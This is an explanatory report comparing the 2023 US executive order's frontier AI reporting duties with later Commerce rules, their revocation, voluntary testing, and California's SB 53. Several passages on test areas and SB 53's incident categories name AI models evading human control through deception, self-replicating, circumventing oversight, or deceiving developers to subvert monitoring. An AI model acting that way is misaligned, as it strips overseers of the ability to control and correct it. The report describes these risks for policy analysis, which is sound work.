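# What became of the 2023 US frontier AI reporting duties: Executive Order 14110 compared with later state laws and federal bills

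## What did the 2023 order make AI developers report?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. Most of it set tasks for federal agencies, but Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to make private companies report to the government on the largest AI models they were training, how they guarded those models, and the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed disclosure laws for the same kind of developer, and Congress is considering its own bills.

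The models at issue are foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. A developer trains one on a very broad body of data and then adapts it to many tasks. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model, and can also retrain it to remove the developer's safeguards. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used in training. It makes a convenient trigger for a legal duty because a developer can work it out from its plans before training begins, which nobody can do for the model's abilities.

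Developers learn what a finished model can do partly through red-team testing, in which testers try to make the model show dangerous abilities or try to break its safeguards. They usually do this privately before release, so without a reporting duty the government learns the results only if the company chooses to share them. Ben Buchanan, then the White House special adviser on AI, said in an interview reported by Carrier Management (2024) that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The timing matters because a developer cannot recall copies of a model's weights once they are public or stolen.

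### The duties in section 4.2

Section 4.2(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (2023, Federal Register) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the main duties on companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, what the order calls a potential dual-use foundation model. The term covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were trained on broad data, were useful in many contexts, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Models counted even if they had safeguards against being used for these tasks. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

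A company in this group had to give the government ongoing reports on its current and planned training of such models. It also had to describe its physical and digital protections against tampering with the training process. An intruder who altered the training data, for instance, could plant a flaw that later tests might miss.

The company also had to report who owned the model's weights, who possessed them, and what it was doing to protect them from theft. A cloud host or business partner may hold a copy of weights that belong to someone else.

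The last of the developers' duties concerned red-team results. Companies were to report how a finished model performed in tests that followed guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards agency, which had 270 days to write it. They also had to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved a model's results. Until the official guidance existed, four areas stood in for it:

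- lowering the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- the possibility that a model could replicate itself or spread.

For these four areas, the duty covered the results of "any" red-team testing the company had conducted, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had no result to report on it. Section 4.2(a) set no pass mark, although Buchanan spoke in the same interview of a bar that companies needed to meet. The section also did not let Commerce hold back a release. The duty was only to report, so its value depended on which tests developers chose to run and what officials did with the information.

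A separate duty covered computing clusters and applied to more than AI developers. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A firm that only rented out machines could fall under this rule without training a model. Cluster reports gave the government a second source of information about the industry, because a developer needs a building and hardware in place before it can carry out a large training run.

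Sections 4.2(c) and (d), on foreign customers of American cloud companies, only directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations, so the duties could not bind anyone until the department finished a rule. A cloud company would have to report whenever a foreign person used its service to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity, and name the customer. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to send the same information to the American provider, which would have to stop supplying any reseller that refused. Under Section 4.2(d), resellers would also have to verify the identity of each foreign account holder and keep a record of the person's name, address, means of payment and contact details, along with the IP addresses and times of each access.

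These cloud provisions had a separate legal basis, an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity, as Biden told Congress in a message printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*. By 29 January 2024, Commerce had proposed a rule on reporting foreign training runs, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

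### How large a model, how large a cluster

Section 4.2(b) left it to Commerce to define and update which models and clusters were large enough to report, and set interim thresholds until it did. A model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations, a figure that later state laws adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23. A computing cluster counted if its machines were in a single datacentre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory carry out 10^20 operations per second for AI training. For the proposed cloud reports, a training run had to exceed 10^26 operations and take place on a cluster of that size.

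A worked example gives a sense of scale. Take a model with 1 trillion parameters and a training set of 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token: two to run the token forward through the model, and four to work backwards and calculate how each weight should change. That gives

6 × (1 × 10^12 parameters) × (17 × 10^12 tokens) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 operations,

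which is just over the line. A cluster at the reporting threshold would need 1.02 × 10^26 ÷ 10^20 seconds for the job, or a little over a million seconds. That is about 12 days. No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for long, and at 40 per cent of it, a plausible figure for a large run, the job would take about a month. The same cluster running flat out would reach the biological threshold in 17 minutes.

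These thresholds were high for their time. Commerce reviewed them in September 2024 and found that 10^26 operations exceeded the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use. For most of the order's life, much of the reporting duty's effect therefore came from its coverage of planned training and intent to develop. A company could have to report on its next model even if none of its models on the market came near the threshold.

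### The Defense Production Act and its critics

Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to report any of this, so Biden based section 4.2(a) on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial readiness. The order relied on Title VII of the Act, which covers information gathering, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. Section 705 of that title allows the president to obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and it expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The order did not use the best-known part of the Act, Title I, which lets the government move its own purchases to the front of a supplier's queue.

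Commerce set out its case for using section 705 in a proposed rule published on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It said that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already build AI into their products, and that foreign rivals are doing the same with the most capable models. Commerce argued that the government therefore needs to know how many American companies are developing such models, in case it has to stimulate production. It also needs to know how companies test the models, because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people, and how they protect them, because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the armed forces depend on. Finally, it needs warning of dangerous abilities that an adversary could use against the country.

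Critics argued at a hearing on 21 March 2024 that this stretched the Act well past its purpose (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the hearing, asked what test results had to do with defence production. She cited a letter in which 20 state attorneys general argued that the Act lets the government promote production but not act as gatekeeper to a new technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, complained that Biden had taken a law meant to encourage production and used it to curb innovation.

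Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another pro-technology group, divided the objection into three parts. He argued that the supply of AI was not under threat, since the United States led the world in AI, and that reporting duties would not have increased the supply even if it had been. He also argued that the Act could not be used to bypass Congress, which had 28 AI bills before it at the time.

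Some of the criticism was exaggerated. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the same hearing that developers would have to submit to red-teaming run by the government, but section 4.2(a) required only the results of the companies' own tests. Mace spoke of companies handing over secrets daily, but the order required reporting "on an ongoing basis". The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, attributed the order to worries about societal harms such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs. That may be true of the order as a whole, but the four test areas in section 4.2 are much closer to ordinary security concerns.

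Chilson's first two points would be strong against an order under Title I, but they are weaker against section 705, which permits studies of an industry's capabilities whether or not anything is in short supply. Commerce had long used it that way. In *Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler* (2024), the department's assistant secretary for export administration told a House subcommittee that Commerce had carried out more than 60 industrial assessments and 150 surveys over 38 years, on subjects from textiles and footwear to semiconductors. A particularly good precedent among her examples is a 2010 assessment of counterfeit electronics in military systems, a problem of quality and security more than of quantity. Its findings eventually led to changes in the law.

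However, her account of the AI survey also gave the critics some support. She said the answers would inform safety and security standards for frontier models and help to develop "guardrails" that developers could adopt. That sounds more like preparing to regulate an industry than surveying it, even if the standards were to be voluntary. Chilson also complained, reasonably, that the order offered no limiting principle. Nearly every advanced technology ends up in some military product, so the reasoning in the proposed rule could justify demands for test data from many industries.

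Other defenders said Biden had invoked the Act because Congress had failed to legislate. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution made this argument at the March hearing, and Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, agreed. He said the sitting Congress had passed 31 laws, half of them to name post offices, and that none of the AI bills looked likely to pass. Congress's inaction explains why a president would turn to an old statute, but it doesn't expand the powers the statute grants.

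Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave a different reply when Representative Jay Obernolte pressed the point at a budget hearing in June 2024. She conceded that AI was not tanks and missiles, but said modern defence also depends on AI, semiconductors, data centres, satellites and drones. The exchange comes from *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation. The foundation, which opposed the reporting duties, answered that semiconductors had at least been in short supply. Under the wording of section 705, Raimondo had the stronger argument for a survey, but a permanent duty to report safety tests, which Commerce proposed next, is harder to justify.

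### From a survey to a proposed rule

Commerce began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. According to Rozman-Kendler, the survey asked how developers were building advanced models and what they were doing to keep them safe and secure. In May she still listed the survey among the department's unfinished work. Under the order's thresholds, developers of small or medium-sized language models did not have to report. Raimondo had described a much broader duty in January at Stanford's Hoover Institution, where she said companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and share the safety data, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review.

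The January survey collected information only once, but Biden had ordered continuing reports. On 9 September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a proposed rule that would require them. The announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls the January survey a pilot, and in it a senior official presents the rule as an extension of the bureau's long practice of surveying defence industries. The proposed rule changed several of the order's interim terms.

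| | 2023 order, interim terms | September 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General models | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | over 10^23 operations | left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | over 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster network | over 100 gigabits per second | over 300 gigabits per second |
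| Cluster location | a single datacentre | no such condition |
| Timing | "on an ongoing basis" | every quarter, looking six months ahead |

The new cluster test tripled the required network speed, which would exclude clusters with slower links. It also dropped the single-datacentre condition, which would bring in machines spread over several buildings or sites if fast enough links joined them. "Without sparsity" means that an owner should ignore the higher speeds that chips can reach by skipping multiplications by zero.

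Commerce also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. A developer who counted the pair as one would put the trillion-parameter model in the example above at about 5 × 10^25 operations and conclude that no report was due. The proposal also defined training broadly, to include fine-tuning after the main run.

Under this procedure, a company that planned to start a 10^26 run in September would have had to email the bureau by 15 April, in a notice covering everything it planned up to 15 October. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. It would have 14 days to refile incomplete answers and seven days to respond to any request for clarification. Once the company had nothing more to report, it would have to confirm that each quarter for seven quarters before it could stop filing. The law firm Arnold &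 Porter (2024) warned clients that the government could compel a company that failed to file to produce the information, and might also prosecute it criminally.

The questions would cover training, weights and red-team results, the three subjects in the order. Commerce added a fourth category for other information about safety and reliability or risks to national security. The notice lists this category as mandated by section 4.2(a)(i), but the order itself lists only the first three. The addition would have let the bureau ask about almost any aspect of a large model's safety without amending the rule.

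The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, which would cost little compared with a training run on this scale. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, still thought quarterly reports unjustified and asked for annual ones. Annual reports would have been easier to prepare but poorly suited to training runs, which can begin and end within a few months.

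By the order's first anniversary, developers of the most powerful systems had notified the Department of Commerce of their red-team results, plans to train powerful models and large computing clusters, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The statement does not mention reports on the ownership and protection of model weights, although the January survey had asked about security. It also mentions safety-testing agreements with two leading developers, but those were a separate arrangement with the department's AI Safety Institute.

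Commerce did not name the companies that reported in that statement, and neither the White House fact sheet of January 2024, Rozman-Kendler's testimony nor the proposed rule identifies any. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) predicted a week after the signing that the duties would apply to companies like OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. That is a sensible guess about who received the survey, but the article was published more than two months before the survey, so it cannot show who answered.

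## What ended when the order was revoked in 2025?

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked executive actions and gives no reason specific to AI.

The revocation immediately ended the instruction to Commerce to make AI developers report. Commerce kept its power to survey industry under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, because a president cannot repeal an act of Congress and the revocation order also preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". Guidance that agencies had already published and agreements they had signed with companies also stayed in place until someone withdrew them.

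Trump's order directed the heads of his domestic and economic policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the 78 revoked actions and look for things to withdraw. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) ordered a separate review for AI by the president's advisers on science, national security, and AI and crypto. They had to identify any action taken under the 2023 order that might conflict with a policy of enhancing "America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to, as far as the law allowed. If they couldn't do this immediately, they had to grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime.

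This left officials a lot of discretion. The order set no deadline for the review beyond "immediately", and it named only two documents for revision, both budget office memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. It did not mention the reporting duties. The new policy's stated aims included national security, so an official could have argued for keeping, for example, the reports on how companies protect model weights from theft.

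### The survey, the proposed rules and the test guidance

The quarterly reporting rule that Commerce proposed in September 2024 never became final, so it was never binding. Commerce could still have finished the rule after Trump revoked the 2023 order by removing the citation to that order. The draft, which the AGORA database of AI policy documents reproduces as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), also cites two authorities that remained in force: the Defense Production Act and Executive Order 13603, a 2012 order that delegates the Act's powers to department heads. The draft contains its own thresholds and definition of a dual-use foundation model, so it did not need the 2023 order to supply them.

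The Commerce Department did not finalize the proposed reporting rule, but it did not promptly withdraw it either, so the proposal seems best described as dormant. The department's agenda of planned rules still listed it at the final-rule stage in September 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). That listing probably reflects inertia more than intent. The same agenda has an entry for rescinding Biden's AI diffusion rule, an export control, but an agency has to act to remove a rule it has already issued, while it can drop a proposal by doing nothing. A 2026 agenda summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg includes the reporting rule among neither pending nor withdrawn rules, though it may have omitted the rule because it covers only trade.

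Commerce had already sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024, before the order was revoked. Neither of Trump's January 2025 orders required the department to cancel the survey or to return or destroy the answers, so the government could keep whatever it had learned. But officials would have learned little from a company's early 2024 training plans about the models it was building by the end of 2025.

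The revocation removed only part of the legal basis for the proposed rule on foreign cloud customers. The rule implemented both the 2023 order and Executive Order 13984, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements in Key Technology*. Trump had signed the older order in the last days of his first term and left it in place in 2025, so the identity checks on foreign customers kept their presidential mandate. The duty to report those customers' large training runs lost its mandate because it came from Biden's order.

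Commerce had completed neither part by March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). The rule was on the agenda in December 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024), but it is missing from the September 2025 highlights.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not finished its guidance on testing. It published a draft on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models in July 2024 and a second version in January 2025, days before the revocation. Following the guidance was always voluntary, but the 2023 order had tied a reporting duty to it, and that duty ended with the order.

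### The testing agreements and CAISI

The government kept one way of learning about models before their release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up inside NIST. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Within months, the institute and its British counterpart had tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

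Although no law required either company to sign, the agreements went further than section 4.2 in one respect, because they let government staff run tests themselves. However, the Congressional Research Service points out that they did not cover other frontier developers or provide for public transparency about the testing.

The institute, which the 2023 order had not created, continued after the revocation. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed under the guise of national security for too long. He made CAISI industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. He also directed it to evaluate foreign AI systems and resist what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

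Lutnick asked the centre to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These are close to the first two test areas in the 2023 order. His examples did not include self-replication, which the order also covered. The Congressional Research Service sees a similar but wider shift in federal policy, from aligning AI with human values (safety) to protecting against threats such as cyberattacks (security).

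The agreements remained in place after the name change. In 2025 CAISI's staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and the company fixed them. The testing was useful, arguably more so than a quarterly report, but it depended on OpenAI's willingness to give CAISI access.

### What companies went on publishing

Developers began publishing safety documents before the order was issued and continued after it was revoked. In July 2023, seven of them promised the White House that they would test models before release and report publicly on the models' abilities and limits. That September, Anthropic introduced the first frontier AI framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined them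 later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Most of these frameworks use capability thresholds. Anthropic's, for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company must apply stronger safeguards, such as tighter security for the model's weights.

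By METR's count, eleven of the twelve frameworks cover the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, and nine cover when or how often the company will test. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. This is a serious omission in the other five, because a test that doesn't do so can make a dangerous model look safe. The frameworks also differ in the risks they cover. Cohere's is mainly about malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory or insecure outputs, and has little to do with the mass-casualty risks that worried the drafters of section 4.2.

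Frameworks describe what companies intend to do, so outsiders relied on system cards for actual test results. Developers publish these reports about particular models, usually at release, and they could be frank. In February 2025, a month after the revocation, OpenAI reported on deep research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes long reports. It found that versions without safeguards were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Under Section 4.2, a company would have reported a finding like that to Commerce, but here OpenAI published it.

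But OpenAI also chose which models to report on. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Under the 2023 order, reporting depended on whether the number of operations used to train a model exceeded a set threshold, which a company could not adjust to suit a release.

Voluntary publication covered the earlier stages of development least. A system card published at release does not cover models still in training or kept for internal use. None of the common elements in METR's analysis concerns planned training runs, the ownership of weights or the location of computing clusters, all of which the order had covered. All twelve frameworks also allow for revision, so a company could loosen its commitments without breaking any law. California's legislators nevertheless built on the practice, requiring the largest developers to publish and follow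 a framework from January 2026.

### Could a president bring the duty back?

A president could order Commerce to collect reports again as long as section 705 of the Defense Production Act is in force. Like most of the Act, section 705 expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four exempt sections, and section 705 is not one of them.

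Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act at least 53 times since 1950, but it let the Act lapse from October to November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Even if Biden's order had survived, Commerce could not have compelled new answers during those weeks. Congress then extended the Act to 30 January 2026 and then to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

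Trump signed the current extension on 2 September 2026 as part of a stopgap spending law, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The law funds the government and extends the Defense Production Act until 11 December 2026, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. The survey power was therefore in force at the start of December 2026, but would lapse within days unless Congress extended it again.

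H.R. 7688 would extend the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031, and the House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). By August the Senate had no matching bill. H.R. 7688 would limit the president's use of Title I, the power to put government orders first, but the Congressional Research Service's summary of the main changes lists no new limit on industry surveys.

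The administration has used the Act for other purposes. Trump invoked it in October 2026 to raise oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). In November, the Pentagon and the Commerce bureau that had drafted the AI reporting rule launched a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America.

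The Commerce Department could send out a new AI survey fairly quickly. Under Biden it took 88 days from the signing of the order, and it might not need a new order this time because the 2012 delegation is still in force. A permanent duty would take longer because it needs a final rule, although a draft exists. Either would revive the objection that a law on defence production does not cover safety tests, an objection the revocation left unresolved. The next president could also cancel the duty as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's.

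From 20 January 2025 until California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, no US law specifically required developers to report on frontier models. General laws on fraud, consumer protection and exports still applied, and American companies that offered models in Europe came under the EU's rules for general-purpose AI in August 2025. But no frontier AI law required a company in the United States to tell an American authority if it planned or finished a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or if its own tests found that the model gave real help with biological weapons.

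## What must developers disclose under California's SB 53?

SB 53 was the second attempt by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, to regulate the largest AI models. His first bill, SB 1047 of 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and it went well beyond reporting. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down completely and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and required them to hire an independent auditor under standards set by a new state board. If a model caused harm, the developer could have been fined up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence, according to the Assembly Committee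 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

The bill would have set a de facto national standard, and the technology industry lobbied hard against it, as Brice (2024) reported in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when the model wasn't used in a high-risk setting. But he wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if it was based on evidence, and gave the US AI Safety Institute's guidance on national security risks as one example of evidence-based work.

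Newsom then commissioned an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommends "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their own models, so the report favours making them disclose the risks they find and what they do about them. It draws a parallel with tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. It also recommends incident reporting, wider whistleblower protection and independent evaluation, but does not endorse any particular bill.

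In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded a pending bill, SB 53, to follow these recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Over the next two months, legislators cut the bill back to address opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for annual independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

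SB 53 differs from SB 1047 mainly in what it requires of developers above the threshold. Both bills set that threshold at 10^26 operations, so Governor Newsom's complaint about size cannot explain why he signed SB 53 but vetoed SB 1047.

### Which developers and which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations in its original run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore qualifies, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

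A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A company that is still planning its first large training run has no duties yet, whereas the 2023 order also covered plans. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to these companies. Because the test is based on revenue, a new company could raise billions from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and still be exempt from most duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

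The duties mostly concern catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
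- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

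SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A model that defrauded a million people of $2,000 each would do $2 billion of damage, but the damage might not qualify if each fraud was a separate incident. A cyberattack in which human criminals closely direct the model also seems to fall outside the definition, however much it costs the victims.

### The published framework

Every large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website. The document has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

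- incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
- setting thresholds to identify models whose abilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
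- protecting unreleased model weights from tampering or theft, including by insiders;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure through internal governance that staff carry out these processes;
- managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The law sets no minimum standard for the practices that developers must disclose. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says a company must explain "whether and how" it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. A company that never uses outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so.

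Most leading developers had already published a framework voluntarily, but a large developer now breaks the law if it fails to follow its own. It must also review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. A company can still weaken a commitment, but it has to do so publicly. The law will probably also make frameworks vaguer, because loose promises are harder to break.

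### Reports on released models and on internal use

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic report need only include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

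Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their framework. They don't need a separate document if their system card contains all this.

OpenAI relied on its own judgment of whether GPT-4.1 counted as a frontier model. Under SB 53, the developer's judgment no longer decides this for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers still have some discretion over updates, because each sets its own criteria for when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report.

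SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation, so a company that keeps a powerful model in-house does not have to publish a report on it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recognised this gap and noted that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment.

SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster response agency, a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. As with red-team results under the 2023 order, the duty covers only assessments a company has made, but a company must carry out any tests it promises in its framework.

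The statute does not define internal use. The more natural reading is a company's own use of the model, for instance to write code or run experiments. The framework provisions support this reading, since they treat a model that circumvents oversight as a risk of internal use. *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), written by lawyers for Inside Global Tech, suggests that the phrase might instead refer to updates or modifications to a model.

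### Which incidents developers must report

Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. If the state designates an equivalent federal rule, the developer may be able to follow that instead.

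| Event | Wording that limits it | Must someone be injured? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft | "results in death or bodily injury" | Yes |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Not necessarily: property damage can be enough |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | "causing death or bodily injury" | Yes |
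| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | No |

SB 53 therefore requires a developer to tell California about the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A developer that loses control of a model and regains it before anyone gets hurt also has no duty to report, unless the model used deception of the kind in the last row. Earlier drafts were broader, but legislators amended the bill in 2025 to limit some of these categories to events that cause actual harm.

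If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of a developer that detects that its model has helped someone make a bioweapon. But if nobody has used the weapon, it is hard to see which of the four categories of incident would apply, so the law may not require the developer to report it.

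Members of the public can report incidents through the same online portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

### Whistleblowers, false statements and penalties

California receives mostly summaries from developers, so it depends on insiders to find out what companies leave out. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not disclosures to the press.

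Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and share the reports with the company's officers and directors every quarter, except that they need not share a report with an officer or director it accuses.

If an employee shows, for example, that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can also award the employee legal fees and order temporary relief before the case ends.

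However, a covered employee is only someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who comes across a danger while working on something else probably doesn't qualify. Legislators removed contractors late in the process, so outside red-teamers and auditors have no protection under this section. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised these amendments for narrowing eligibility.

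California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of law, and SB 53 expressly preserves it, so "illusion" goes too far. A large developer that ignores its own framework now violates the law, and an engineer outside the safety team can report that with legal protection. But the engineer lacks the special protection for reporting a danger that involves no legal violation, which was the gap the expert report had identified.

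SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that has only just passed the revenue test, and far less for the leading developers. The bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry them more. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones must report incidents but face no civil penalty under SB 53 if they don't.

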